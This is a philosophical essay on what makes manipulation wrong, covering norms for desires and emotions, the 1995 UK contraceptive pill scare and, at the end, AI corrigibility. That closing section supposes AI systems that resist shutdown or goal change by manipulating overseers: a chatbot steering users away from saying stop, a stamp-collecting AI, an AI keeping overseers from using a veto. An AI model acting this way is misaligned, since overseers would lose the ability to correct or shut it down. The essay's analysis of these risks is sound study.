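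In an example from the encyclopedia's entry, Ava is an environmental activist who has come to believe she ought to extinguish all human life. Suppose she can't bring herself to want to. A recruiter shows her films of burning forests until she does, so that her desire matches her judgment. Later, a friend plays her recordings of children laughing until the desire disappears, though her judgment stays the same. By Noggle's norm, the recruiter has improved Ava's desires and the friend has made them worse.

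The norm gives this result even in an account that is supposed to be objective. Whether Ava's desire matches her judgment is an objective fact, which neither the recruiter's opinion nor the friend's can change. But under this norm, what she ought to want depends on her own judgment. An objective standard that uses Noggle's norm is therefore target-relative for desires.

A defender could reply that Ava's belief about what she ought to do is false, so she already falls short of the norm for beliefs. If her beliefs about reasons should be true and her desires should match those beliefs, then a person who met both norms would want what there is in fact most reason to do, so the two norms together produce a substantive ideal. This is a good reply, but it assumes that there are truths about what people have most reason to do, including what ends they should have, and followers of Hume doubt that.

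It also leaves open what to say about people who meet only one of the norms. A dispute about how to state structural norms helps here. On a "narrow-scope" reading, if Ava believes that she ought to extinguish human life, rationality requires her to intend to do it. On a "wide-scope" reading, rationality requires only that she either intend to do it or give up the belief. Defenders of the narrow reading object that dropping a belief merely because one doesn't intend to act on it seems less rational than forming an intention because of what one believes. But an objective standard seems to need the wide reading, which lets us say that Ava's friend has left her with a conflict and that the right way to resolve it is to give up the belief.

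### Wanting what is good

An objective standard could instead have a substantive norm for desires, and the simplest candidate is that people should want what is good. Allan Hazlett, a philosopher at Washington University in St. Louis, defends a version of this idea in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism* (2024). He follows Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that goodness is to desire what truth is to belief, so a desire is accurate if its object is good, just as a belief is accurate if it is true. This contradicts Hume's second premise because it treats desires as evaluations, which can be wrong.

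However, Hazlett doesn't think it irrational to want something that you believe isn't good. If it were, nihilists, who think that nothing matters, could not rationally care about anything, even their friends. Hazlett concludes that they can go on caring without being irrational. A conflict between desire and judgment violates Noggle's norm however good the object is. For Hazlett, a desire is inaccurate when its object is bad, whatever the person thinks of it.

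Accuracy in this sense doesn't settle how strong a desire should be, which is a problem if we want to use it to explain manipulation. When Satan tempts the fasting Christ with bread, the bread itself isn't bad. Silk shirts are soft and look nice, so they are presumably good to some extent too. Galbraith complains that the consumer has a passion for them. To capture that complaint, we would have to add that a desire should be no stronger than the goodness of its object warrants, and then decide how good silk shirts are.

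Another problem is that people care more about some people than others. Suppose two mothers each want their own daughter to win the same scholarship. The two outcomes can't each be better overall than the other. So if wanting something means seeing it as the better outcome, at least one mother is mistaken, though neither seems to be. Milona and Schroeder, in *Desiring Under the Proper Guise*, argue that on the most plausible versions of this view, people's desires would be systematically mistaken. They take this as evidence against the view, because it is hard to see why we should interpret a mental state as representing something it regularly misrepresents.

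Hazlett (2018), in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, responds that partial attitudes, such as our special concern for ourselves, are a kind of illusion. That may be a consistent view of desire, but it would be a strange basis for a theory of manipulation. If a mother's special hopes for her daughter are an illusion, then a grandmother who deliberately encourages them by showing the mother old photographs moves her further from the ideal, yet nobody would call this manipulation.

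Milona and Schroeder prefer to say that desires represent reasons. A mother who wants her daughter to win sees the approaching deadline as a reason for her to help her daughter with the application. Another applicant's mother sees a similar reason to help her own daughter, and both can be right. This view seems more promising for an objective standard because it allows different people to have different reasons, while each can still be wrong about her own.

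Both views may make desire too much like belief. Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* reconstructs Williams's objection that it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting something to thinking of it as good. A man may want to visit every railway station in the country without thinking there is anything good about doing so. If Williams is right, the worthlessness of the project doesn't show that the man is mistaken. At the opposite extreme, Alex Gregory's *Desire as Belief* (2021) argues that desires are just beliefs with a particular normative content. Desires could then be mistaken, but Skinner's students would have to have given him a belief about what he had reason to do, and the story was meant to be a case in which they didn't.

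### Wanting what an informed person would want

Peter Railton and Michael Smith try to keep the connection with the person's own desires while allowing that she may be wrong. In Railton's 1986 article *Moral Realism*, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he were fully informed and rational, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton thinks this is what makes clear fluids good for Lonnie. Smith gives a similar account of reasons in *The Moral Problem* (1994), on which we have reason to do whatever we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational.

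As a norm for desires, this fits many complaints about manipulation. If a salesman talks a man into wanting a sports car, the man may say afterwards that he would never have wanted it if he had known what it cost to run. The norm also depends less on the target's present opinions than Noggle's does, because Lonnie can be wrong about what to drink even if he has thought about it carefully. But it may not be fully objective. Smith hoped that fully rational people would all come to want the same things. If they wouldn't, then what someone ought to want still depends on the desires he starts with.

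The encyclopedia's entry on structural rationality mentions the objection that accounts like Smith's may leave it indeterminate what a person's reasons are, because there is usually more than one way to make her attitudes coherent. Suppose a surgeon wants to live quietly and to run a busy hospital. One improved version of her would give up the hospital, and another the quiet life. If an ambitious colleague encourages her to want the hospital more, the account doesn't determine whether he has moved her toward her ideal or away from it.

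More information can also change what people want without correcting a mistake. Allan Gibbard suggested that someone who vividly imagined what was going on in other people's digestive systems might no longer want to eat in company. That wouldn't show that anything was wrong with wanting to eat with friends.

Manipulation raises a further difficulty because a conditioned desire may survive any amount of information. Suppose a father taught his son, by years of praise and coldness, to want a military career more than anything. At forty the son learns exactly how his father did it, and he still wants the career. His informed self would approve of the desire because his informed self has it too. We could require the informed self to drop any desires that manipulation produced, but then we would need to know what manipulation is before applying the norm that was supposed to define it.

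### Future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought that some desires are irrational whatever else the person wants or knows. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that the names of the days are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would.

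Parfit designed the case to remove anything that Hume could object to. The man has no false beliefs, he chooses effective means to his ends, and his preferences at any one time don't seem to contradict each other. But it seems irrational to prefer agony to mild pain merely because the agony will fall on a Tuesday. If it is irrational, at least one desire can violate a substantive norm.

Sharon Street replied in a 2009 article, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She thinks a person's reasons depend on his own evaluative attitudes. According to Street, the man seems irrational largely because we imagine him as otherwise like us. Agony on a Tuesday would disrupt the plans and concerns of someone like us, so the choice would be a mistake by his own standards. If we remove all those concerns and make him perfectly coherent, we are imagining a creature very different from any human being.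 Street thinks it is then no longer obvious that he is mistaken rather than very strange.

The example of the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays is hard to use to settle this dispute, because each side can explain why he seems so odd. The dispute matters less for manipulation than for the theory of reasons, because manipulators seldom try to give people desires that nobody has. Ordinary desires are easier to arouse and more useful. The closest everyday case is probably a customer who buys a sofa because he pays nothing until January. If the advertisement makes him care less about the money he will owe in January merely because January is far away, his attitude is a little like the indifference to Tuesdays. But his attitude is extremely common, and philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational.

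### Huckleberry Finn

Noggle's norm and his argument about pressure both depend on the assumption that something has gone wrong when people act against their own judgment. An episode in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* casts doubt on this. Huck is traveling by raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is wrong because it robs Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to report him. Two men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck can't give Jim up. He says that the man is white, lets them think there is smallpox on board, and feels afterwards that he has done wrong.

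One reading of this, popularized by Jonathan Bennett, is that Huck's sympathy conflicts with the bad morality he grew up with. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She thinks he has come to see Jim as a person like himself and is responding to the facts that make it right to protect him, although he would never describe it that way. She and Timothy Schroeder call this "inverse akrasia", doing the right thing while believing that it is wrong. In *Desire That Amounts to Knowledge* (2021), Hazlett similarly suggests that a person can know that something is good by desiring it, even if she doesn't believe that it is good. Huck seems to fit this description.

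Arpaly also thinks that acting against one's judgment can be more rational, not only morally better. In a 2000 article, she describes Emily, who has always believed she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, Emily becomes restless and sad because of what are in fact good reasons against her being there. She still thinks she ought to stay, but she leaves. Arpaly thinks Emily's feelings responded to her reasons better than her deliberation did.

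Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions with different arguments, but the matter remains disputed. In *Is the Enkratic Principle a Requirement of Rationality?*, Reisner (2013) argues that the principle against akrasia, in its classic form, may not be a requirement of rationality. In *Rational Akrasia*, Brunero (2013) contends that the arguments Robert Audi and others have given for rational akrasia fail. One can accept Brunero's conclusion and still admire Huck. On a wide-scope reading of the principle, Huck's attitudes conflict, but the one he ought to change is his opinion of helping Jim.

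In the novel, as Huck paddles off to report Jim, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick and his resolve weakens, which is part of why he doesn't report Jim. Suppose Jim has guessed what Huck is up to and says this to make it harder for him. Jim is then pressuring Huck, and the pressure works by getting Huck to act against his own judgment. If akrasia is always a mistake, then Jim has manipulated Huck.

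Noggle could accept this and add that Jim was entirely justified. Most philosophers agree that manipulation is sometimes right, and Jim had an unusually good excuse. But it is odd to say that Jim induced a mistake, since he prevented Huck from making a terrible one.

Noggle could instead say that an akratic choice is a mistake only if the person really has more reason to choose otherwise. This would clear Jim of manipulation, but it would also clear some people who do manipulate others. Suppose a rival who wants Emily's laboratory bench sulks and snipes at her until she leaves. She goes only because she can't stand another scene. Leaving is best for her, so by this test the rival hasn't manipulated her.

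Jim's case seems to differ from the rival's in what moves the other person. Arpaly and Schroeder's later work helps explain this difference. According to a review of their book *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that people deserve praise for a good action if and only if they act from good will, which consists in intrinsic desires for the right ends. Jim's words draw Huck's attention to Jim's friendship and trust, which are good reasons not to betray him. The rival's sniping gives Emily no information about whether she should be a chemist. So pressure that makes someone act well may still be manipulation if it gets her to act for a poor reason. This explains both cases, but it creates a problem for Noggle. Emily's akrasia is no longer what makes the rival's pressure manipulative, and the theory becomes much more like Massimo Renzo's, on which people can fall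 short by doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

### The hallway and the silk shirts

Skinner looks like the clearest case of a faulty desire. If conditioning made him want to move toward the door without making him believe he had a reason to, his desire violates Noggle's norm. He resembles Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything. Being near a door is not good in itself, and a fully informed Skinner would presumably prefer not to feel drawn to it. Parfit might think that nothing about the object of such a desire justifies it. Only Hume would find nothing to criticize, because the desire involves no false belief.

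But Noggle adds in a note that his verdict depends on how the process worked. If Skinner had instead come to believe that his lecture was more interesting the closer he was to the door, his desire would have matched his judgment. We can also suppose that he noticed his students listened only when he moved toward the door, and decided to move there to keep their attention. His belief about the students would be true, and his desire would be sensible. The students would still have got him into the hallway as a joke, but by arranging his circumstances, which Noggle hesitated to call manipulation in 1996 and only later called situational manipulation.

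Advertising can produce a desire for silk shirts in several ways. Suppose three shoppers have seen the same campaign. The misled shopper wants silk shirts because he falsely believes that they will get him promoted. The reluctant shopper thinks they are a waste of money, but after months of seeing handsome men in silk ads, he wants one more than anything else he could buy. The contented shopper knows what the shirts cost and what they are like, thinks they are worth the price, and enjoys wearing them, but he would never have thought of buying one without the campaign.

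| Is the desire faulty? | Skinner, if conditioned | Misled shopper | Reluctant shopper | Contented shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume: only through a false belief | No | Only his belief is | No | No |
| Noggle: if it conflicts with his own judgment | Yes | Only his belief is | Yes | No |
| Goodness: if its object isn't good enough to warrant it | Yes, unless an attentive class makes the move worthwhile | Yes, unless the shirts are worth as much to him for other reasons | Yes, if the shirts really are a waste | Only if he overrates the shirts |
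| Informed desire: if he wouldn't want himself to have it | Probably | Yes, if the promotion was the only attraction | Probably | No, if he would still approve of it |
| Parfit: if it is irrational in itself | Perhaps | Only his belief is | No | No |

On all five views, the misled shopper makes a mistake, although for Hume, Noggle and Parfit the mistake is in what he believes. Critics of that campaign therefore don't need a theory of desire. On most of the views, something is also wrong with Skinner's desire, at least if he saw no reason to move, and a defender of an objective standard can be fairly confident of this. The reluctant shopper's case is less certain. He disapproves of his own desire, but so did Huck, and someone who has always thought it sinful to wear anything comfortable may be better off if an advertisement weakens his resolve.

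None of the views clearly implies that the contented shopper's desire is mistaken, although his case is closest to the one that worried Galbraith, who argued that producers can't justify making goods by pointing to wants they created. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that we would have hardly any of our wants if we lived alone. People learn to want novels and music from others, and nobody thinks these wants are unimportant for that reason. Hayek seems right about the norms for desires. The fact that a campaign created a desire doesn't show that the desire conflicts with the person's judgment or that its object is worthless.

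Advertisers may also seldom have this kind of power. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation cites Robert Arrington, who argued that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips, who collected a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate its influence. But even if a campaign did make the contented shopper want silk shirts, a critic who says it manipulated him has to object to how it created the desire, because there is no agreement that anything is wrong with wanting them.

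## Whether emotions can be mistaken

Hume thought that anger, like desire, can't be mistaken, because it no more refers to anything than a man's height does. But people are usually angry with someone about something. If a man is angry with his brother for selling the family piano, and then learns that his brother never sold it, he will probably admit that he was wrong to be angry, whereas it makes no sense to say that someone is wrong to be a certain height.

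Many philosophers explain this by saying that emotions present their objects in particular ways. Fear presents a dog as dangerous, anger presents a remark as a wrong, and envy presents a rival as having something good that one lacks. An emotion is fitting if its object is as the emotion presents it. Fear fits a dog that bites strangers, but not a friendly old spaniel. On this view, fit is to emotions roughly what truth is to beliefs, so there is more basis for applying an objective standard to emotions than to the contented shopper's desire for silk shirts.

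### Fit, morality and usefulness

"Appropriate" doesn't always mean "fitting". In a 2000 article that Yao calls "now-canonical", Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned philosophers not to confuse an emotion's fit with its moral propriety. Amusement fits a funny joke. If the joke is also racist, there may be moral reasons not to be amused, but they don't make the joke less funny. They call it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion doesn't fit from the fact that it would be wrong to feel it. According to a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), they also reject testing for fit by asking what a virtuous person would feel, because virtuous people don't fear everything that is fearsome.

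An emotion's usefulness is also separate from its fit. A climber on a crumbling ledge is in danger, so her fear is fitting, but if it makes her hands shake she would be better off without it.

These distinctions affect what counts as manipulation. Suppose Ann and her friend applied for the same job and the friend got it. A colleague who enjoys making trouble keeps telling Ann, truthfully, how good the job is, until she envies her friend. Envy is an ugly feeling, but it fits, because the friend has something good that Ann lacks. If the norm for emotions is fit, the colleague has been malicious but hasn't manipulated Ann, as long as her envy isn't excessive. If the norm were moral propriety, he would have manipulated her, but a comedian would also be manipulating her if he got her to laugh at a funny joke she ought not to laugh at.

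D'Arms and Jacobson also distinguish an emotion's kind, which they call its "shape", from its size. If a man envies his neighbor's car and the car is no better than his own, his envy is the wrong kind of response. If the car is slightly better and he lies awake over it for a week, his envy is the right kind but too big. Paul gets the kind wrong when he stirs up anger over a cancelled picnic that calls only for regret. Guilt trips more often produce too much guilt than the wrong kind of emotion, because the target has usually done something a little inconsiderate.

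To tell one kind of emotion from another, we need to know what each presents. Noggle points out that sadness, anger, annoyance and shame are all appropriate only for someone who wants things to be different from how she thinks they are, yet they are appropriate in different conditions. Something besides that desire must therefore distinguish them.

### Anger that fits and does harm

For anger, Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, says what this is. If I am disappointed that you betrayed me, I wish you hadn't. If I am angry, my anger presents the betrayal as something you shouldn't have done. On her account, a person's anger is apt, or fitting, only if

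1. what she is angry about really is a moral violation;
2. she knows about it, or at least has it as a reason of her own;
3. it is the reason she is angry; and
4. her anger is in proportion to it.

Srinivasan doesn't offer this as a complete analysis. Someone who gets angry at everything a friend does fails the third condition, even if the friend has in fact lied to her. Someone who stays furious for life because a guest lied about liking her cooking fails the fourth. If a person has good grounds for believing, falsely, that someone wronged her, Srinivasan is inclined to say her anger is excused but not apt.

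Srinivasan's main subject is anger that is apt but makes things worse. She begins with the 1965 Cambridge Union debate between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr. Baldwin described what white Americans had done to black Americans. Buckley agreed that the situation was "dastardly", but warned that black anger would lead to self-destruction and meet with white violence. Srinivasan is willing to suppose that such anger is counterproductive, but denies that this settles whether to be angry. If an unfaithful lover says, "Don't be angry, it will only make me cheat more," he has given a further reason for anger and no reason to think it misplaced.

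She thinks people in this position lose something whichever way they choose. They can try to improve their situation, or they can register how bad it is by being angry about it, which she compares to appreciating something's beauty instead of merely knowing that it is beautiful. She calls it an "affective injustice" that victims of injustice have to make this choice.

So it matters how one person calms another down. Suppose an employee is furious because her manager cheated her out of a bonus. A colleague tells her, truthfully, that shouting at the manager will hurt her chances of getting the money. That gives her a reason to keep quiet without suggesting that she has no right to be angry. The manager tells her that she is being hysterical, until she feels ashamed of her anger. Srinivasan describes bigots who do something similar when they call a woman shrill, which makes her anger seem to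 have a cause but no justification. By an objective standard the manager is manipulating his employee, even if she is better off calm, because he has replaced her fitting anger with shame that doesn't fit her situation.

It is less clear whether the manager would manipulate her by taking away her anger without making her ashamed, perhaps by charming her until she no longer minds. That depends on whether people fall short when they lack a fitting emotion, or only when they have an unfitting one. Srinivasan imagines a person who does her duty in every way but feels nothing about injustice. In Srinivasan's view, this person has done nothing wrong, but something is missing in her. If that counts as falling short, the manager also manipulates when he uses charm.

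### Hansel, Jack and the agenda

An emotion can fit its object and still mislead someone, because emotions also guide attention. Ronald de Sousa, whom Noggle quotes, holds that an emotion limits the information people take into account, the inferences they draw and the options they consider. He compares this to a committee chairman setting an agenda, because the questions asked heavily influence the answers. This idea is the basis for Noggle's norm that emotions should make relevant things stand out.

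Jill's anxiety about her job shows why this norm has to be separate from fit. Her employer may really be considering layoffs, and she may be no more anxious than that threat warrants. When Jack brings up the layoffs while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, her anxiety is still fitting, but it draws her attention to something irrelevant to the decision.

The verdict can change with the facts. Suppose that visiting Jill's family means buying two plane tickets, while Jack's family lives down the road. Jill's possible loss of salary is then relevant, and by an objective standard Jack's reminder brings her attention closer to where it should be, whatever he hoped to achieve. (If he goes on to bully her, that is a separate matter.) By Noggle's own standard, whether the reminder is manipulative depends on whether Jack thought the layoffs were relevant.

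Hansel's sulk is more complicated, because it seems to create a reason as well as exaggerate one. If he is really unhappy about having Lebanese food, Gretel's sympathy fits, and his unhappiness is a fact that a friend might well take into account. But they agreed to take turns, presumably so that they wouldn't have to work out every evening who minds more. His preference should therefore count for less than hers on this occasion, and she makes a mistake if his sulk distorts her deliberation by making it count for more.

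Without that agreement, it would be much harder to say how much weight Gretel should give to Hansel's gloom. If Lebanese food makes him ill and he is too embarrassed to say so, his gloom might even draw her attention to something she ought to consider.

### The 1995 pill scare

A true statement can also make people too afraid. In October 1995, the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer contraceptive pills containing desogestrel or gestodene doubled the risk of blood clots compared with older pills. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) describes this as a 100 percent increase.

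The percentage doesn't show how large the risk was. Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament, gives official estimates of about 15 cases a year per 100,000 women on older pills containing levonorgestrel, and about 30 on the newer ones. The difference is 15 extra cases per 100,000 women, or about one in 6,700, which is close to Gigerenzer's figure of one in 7,000. *Risk Communication*, by Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, adds figures for women who weren't taking the pill and for pregnancy. Later estimates come from the European Medicines Agency's *Benefits of combined hormonal contraceptives (CHCs) continue to outweigh risks* (2014). The table converts all these figures to cases per 100,000 women.

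| Situation | Estimates from the time of the scare | European Medicines Agency, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Not pregnant and not on the pill | 10 | 20 |
| On an older pill with levonorgestrel | 15 | 50–70 |
| On a newer pill with desogestrel or gestodene | 30 | 90–120 |
| Pregnant | 60 | Not given |

At the midpoints of the 2014 ranges, the newer pills cause about 45 extra cases per 100,000 women, or one in about 2,200. This absolute difference is three times as large as officials thought in 1995, although the relative increase is smaller, at about 75 percent. *Combined Oral Contraceptives and the Risk of Thrombosis* (2025) still reports a higher risk with desogestrel and gestodene than with levonorgestrel, supporting the original warning.

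In 1995, a woman on one of the newer pills had reason to be concerned enough to ask her doctor about switching, which was roughly the official advice. The Health Secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that women should keep taking their pills until they had seen a doctor, and that the risk was about half the risk in pregnancy (Hansard 1995). But many women simply stopped. Gigerenzer reports an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer put the number at 13,600, an increase of almost 9 percent after a period of decline, along with 26,000 additional conceptions. The timing suggests that the warning caused much of the increase, but it can't establish exactly how much.

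(The two accounts also give very different costs to the health service, £4–6 million and £46 million. The larger figure would come to about £3,400 per abortion, so it is probably a misprint for the smaller one.)

By the 1995 figures, a woman who stopped taking her pills for fear of a clot and then became pregnant doubled her risk of one. We can't be sure how many women were afraid, and politicians disagreed about it at the time. The Labour MP Gwyneth Dunwoody said that women had been "absolutely frightened out of their lives". Dorrell replied that the women who called the official helpline were calm. But the callers who got through may not be typical of the women who stopped taking their pills, and some women may have stopped out of caution rather than fear. If a woman was terrified, her fear was the right kind of response, because clots are dangerous, but it was much too strong.

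A woman who heard only "100 percent" may not have been foolish, because she had no way of knowing how small the risk was. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer point out that a doubled risk is a 100 percent increase whether the original risk was tiny or large. Her fear was reasonable given what she had heard, but it didn't fit the actual danger, so the choice between truth and evidence as a norm for belief comes up again.

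This wasn't manipulation, although the four conditions for an objective standard come close to implying that it was. Officials intentionally influenced women's beliefs about the pills, and as a result some women's fear moved further from the norm. But the officials were reporting a finding, and they asked women to carry on as before, which suggests they weren't trying to cause alarm. So the example supports Hanna's extra condition that manipulators use nonrational means. Alternatively, we could require that a manipulator intend to affect the particular attitude that goes wrong. The officials meant to change women's beliefs about the risk, not to frighten them.

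A company selling an older pill might put "100 PERCENT" on posters in red letters because its research shows that the percentage scares women more than "one in 7,000". The figure and the fear would be the same, but the company would be manipulating its customers. Gigerenzer allows for both possibilities, since he says that people often, but not always, use confusing figures as a deliberate tactic.

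### How much anger is due?

Noggle's doubts about an objective standard for emotions came partly from everyday disagreements about which feelings are appropriate. Moral disagreements add to the difficulty with anger. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds Srinivasan's argument persuasive but observes that if anger is apt when it responds to a moral violation, we need an independent theory of morality to judge when it is apt. A man who thinks that all taxation is theft will find anger at the tax office apt, and we can't show that he is wrong just by analyzing anger.

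Some philosophers think anger is never apt. Martha Nussbaum, as Srinivasan describes her view, argues that anger involves either the false belief that revenge will undo the harm or a morally suspect desire to lower the offender's status. She makes an exception for what she calls "transition-anger". If she is right, nearly everyone who stirs up anger moves people away from the ideal, including someone who makes a crowd angry about a massacre. Srinivasan replies that anger needn't include a desire for revenge. When a friend betrays us, we may only want her to recognize the pain she has caused.

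The size of an emotion raises a more technical problem. If fit works like truth, an emotion of the wrong size should misrepresent something. Clarke and Rawling argue in *True Blame* that blaming emotions can differ in size without differing in what they represent, at least on the usual philosophical accounts. Suppose two people find out that a colleague has stolen twenty dollars. Both see it as a petty theft, but one is annoyed for an afternoon and the other seethes for a year. The second has overreacted, even though both think the theft was equally bad. A defender of the objective standard can accept this and treat proportion as a separate norm, but emotions then resemble beliefs less closely than they seemed to.

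The best reply to the problem of disagreement is that we can be sure of rough judgments even when we aren't sure of precise ones. Nobody can say exactly how angry to be at someone who lied about a meal, but lifelong fury is plainly too much. Srinivasan thinks the demands of aptness are fairly low. Just as people can know things without being perfect reasoners, they can be aptly angry without getting the target and the amount exactly right.

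This leaves some cases that the standard doesn't settle. Suppose Ben forgets his sister's birthday, and reasonable people would put the guilt he should feel anywhere from 2 to 4 on a scale of ten. If his mother talks him from 3 up to 9, he ends up feeling far too guilty, while if she talks him from 0 up to 3, he ends up closer to what he should feel. But if she talks him from 2 up to 4, the standard doesn't determine whether his guilt has become more or less fitting, and a skilled guilt-tripper may rarely need to push someone beyond the reasonable range.

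### What people care about

Another doubt is that whether an emotion fits may depend on the person who has it. When a football team loses, it makes sense for a lifelong supporter to be miserable, but it would be odd if her neighbor, who has never watched a match, felt the same. In *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin holds that emotions are ways of engaging with the world that express a person's cares, concerns and commitments, so whether they fit is relative to the person. He rejects the idea that they fit by representing their objects accurately. Noggle's account is already partly relative to the person, because it makes joy appropriate for someone who wants a thing and believes she has it.

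But a standard can be relative to a person without depending on her opinion. Peanuts are safe for most people but dangerous to someone with a peanut allergy, whether or not she knows she has it. Similarly, it may be an objective fact that a man's death calls for more grief from his daughter than from his dentist. An objective standard can therefore depend on what people care about.

The difficulty is that manipulators can change what people care about. If a cult gets a recruit to care about nothing but its leader's approval, she will be devastated when he frowns at her, and her devastation will fit what she now cares about. To say that something has gone wrong, we would have to criticize her for caring so much about his approval. We can't always do this by appealing to norms for emotions, because, as Noggle acknowledges in a note, emotions help determine what is important to us as well as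 draw our attention to it. The claim that no one's frown is worth that much is a judgment about what is worth caring about, and such judgments are as hard to defend as judgments about which desires are good.

### Dangerous and shameful

The definitions may also be circular. According to the review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, D'Arms and Jacobson hold that being fearsome means meriting fear, not actually causing it. Saying that fear fits what is fearsome then only means that fear fits when it is merited, which doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a politician's speech has made her too afraid.

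We can often avoid the circle for fear by talking about harm. Officials could estimate the number of blood clots without knowing how anyone felt about them. We can talk about wrongs for anger, as long as we don't define a wrong as whatever merits anger. "Shameful" has no such obvious substitute. When a father makes his daughter ashamed of wanting to study music, he thinks her ambition is shameful and she may come to agree, and we can't show that they are mistaken by counting something, as we could with blood clots.

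People do argue about what is shameful, though, and some of their arguments are better than others. They point to cruelty, cowardice or broken promises. The father can't point to anything like that, since his daughter's ambition harms nobody and breaks no promise. We can compare cases in this way even if the definition of shame is circular, just as we can recognize a bad joke without a definition of "funny". But the circularity gives someone with a very different idea of shame less reason to be convinced, so an objective standard is easier to defend for fear and anger than for shame.

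### Diseased lungs and starving children

A theory of manipulation also has to leave room for emotional appeals that most people think are legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking or of texting while driving, and appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do. It points out that even if some emotional appeals count as rational persuasion, we still have to say which ones are manipulative. Under an objective standard, an emotional appeal is manipulative if it leaves people's emotions or attention further from what the situation calls for.

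Suppose a smoker can recite the statistics on lung cancer but feels nothing about them. Then a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet frightens him. He has learned nothing new, but his fear now fits the danger better, so the photograph hasn't manipulated him. His wife, who also smokes, is already so terrified of cancer that she can't sleep, and the same photograph makes her more afraid. By the standard, its effect on her has the same fault as the effects of manipulation.

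Health officials can't print a different packet for each smoker, so it seems reasonable to judge the warning by its likely effect on most of the people who see it. A defender of the warnings therefore has to find out whether most smokers fear smoking too little or too much.

The smoker should also be afraid for the right reason. Suppose that a film makes him exactly as afraid of smoking as he should be, but does it with sinister music and a disease that smokers almost never get. His fear has nothing to do with the illnesses that smoking is likely to give him, so if we extend Srinivasan's third condition from anger to fear, it isn't apt. He is like the customer who correctly believes that a remedy works, but believes it because a salesman showed him only the favorable studies.

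Appeals to the Golden Rule can mislead people by drawing their attention to the wrong thing. If a boy is about to throw away another child's drawing, asking him how he would feel usually directs his attention to what matters. But a defense lawyer might ask jurors how they would feel in prison, when their job is to decide whether her client committed the robbery. Their sympathy may be fitting, since prison is miserable, but it is irrelevant to the verdict.

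In Noggle's example, a vivid description of starving children is legitimate because the speaker wants their suffering to get the weight he thinks it deserves. An objective standard depends instead on the weight it actually deserves. Philosophers disagree about how much people should do for distant strangers, but a rough judgment is enough here. A child's starvation matters more than most of what a comfortable person thinks about in a day, and someone who shrugs it off is giving it too little weight.

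The mistake account might permit too much. If people ought to feel as sad as all the suffering in the world warrants, then nobody is ever sad enough, and a charity could use any amount of weeping and violin music without manipulating anyone. We could reply that this much sadness is permissible but not required, so people who feel little aren't making a mistake. A vivid, honest description then neither corrects a mistake nor creates one, so it still isn't manipulation.

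The norm for attention still limits emotional appeals. A person deciding whether to give fifty dollars needs to consider whether the money will reach the children as well as how they are suffering. If most of it goes to the charity's managers, and the film keeps her too upset to ask about that, the charity has manipulated her, even if she is no sadder than she should be.

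## What an AI would need to know to apply the standard

The manipulators so far have mostly been people. AI researchers want a standard for manipulation partly because they may need to correct a system after they have built it. An AI is corrigible if it lets its overseers do this. (An overseer is a person with authority to correct, retrain or shut down an AI system.) Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote the best-known definition, from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. On this definition, a corrigible AI

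1. tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. doesn't attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least to report that they are broken; and
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even if it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The ban on manipulation matters because a shutdown button is useless if an AI can manipulate people into not wanting to press it. Carey and Everitt imagine a highly competent chatbot trained to maximize how long a person talks to it. It could disobey an instruction to stop, perhaps by opening a new window, but it could also steer the conversation so that the person never gives the instruction.

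LessWrong's *Corrigibility*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum that hosted much of this debate, explains why many other goals would have the same effect. If programmers change a stamp-collecting AI so that it prefers bottle caps, it will end up with fewer stamps. An AI that wants stamps therefore has a reason to prevent the change, and it could do so by convincing the programmers that they prefer stamps too.

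Giving the AI a kinder goal may not be enough. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an AI with a correct goal of human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but might still have a reason to make sure that its overseers never use their veto, since preventing a veto needn't hurt anyone. Even if manipulating the overseers did hurt them, the harm might count for very little to an AI that adds up everyone's welfare, because ten overseers in a population of eight billion are only one person in every 800 million. Clark's argument assumes that the AI treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being open to correction. An AI that thought it might be wrong about its goal would have a reason to leave the veto alone.

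### The hope for a standard without values

A corrigible AI therefore needs to be able to tell manipulation from honest advice. An objective standard looks attractive because, if manipulating people just means moving them away from truth and good evidence, an AI could avoid it without learning what its overseers value. For example, whether a system has a flaw, or whether a test result is evidence of one, doesn't depend on who is overseeing the system.

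It would be convenient if an AI could apply the standard without understanding human values. Corrigibility is supposed to protect people when they have failed to give an AI the right values. If an AI had to understand those values to be corrigible, the protection might fail just when people needed it.

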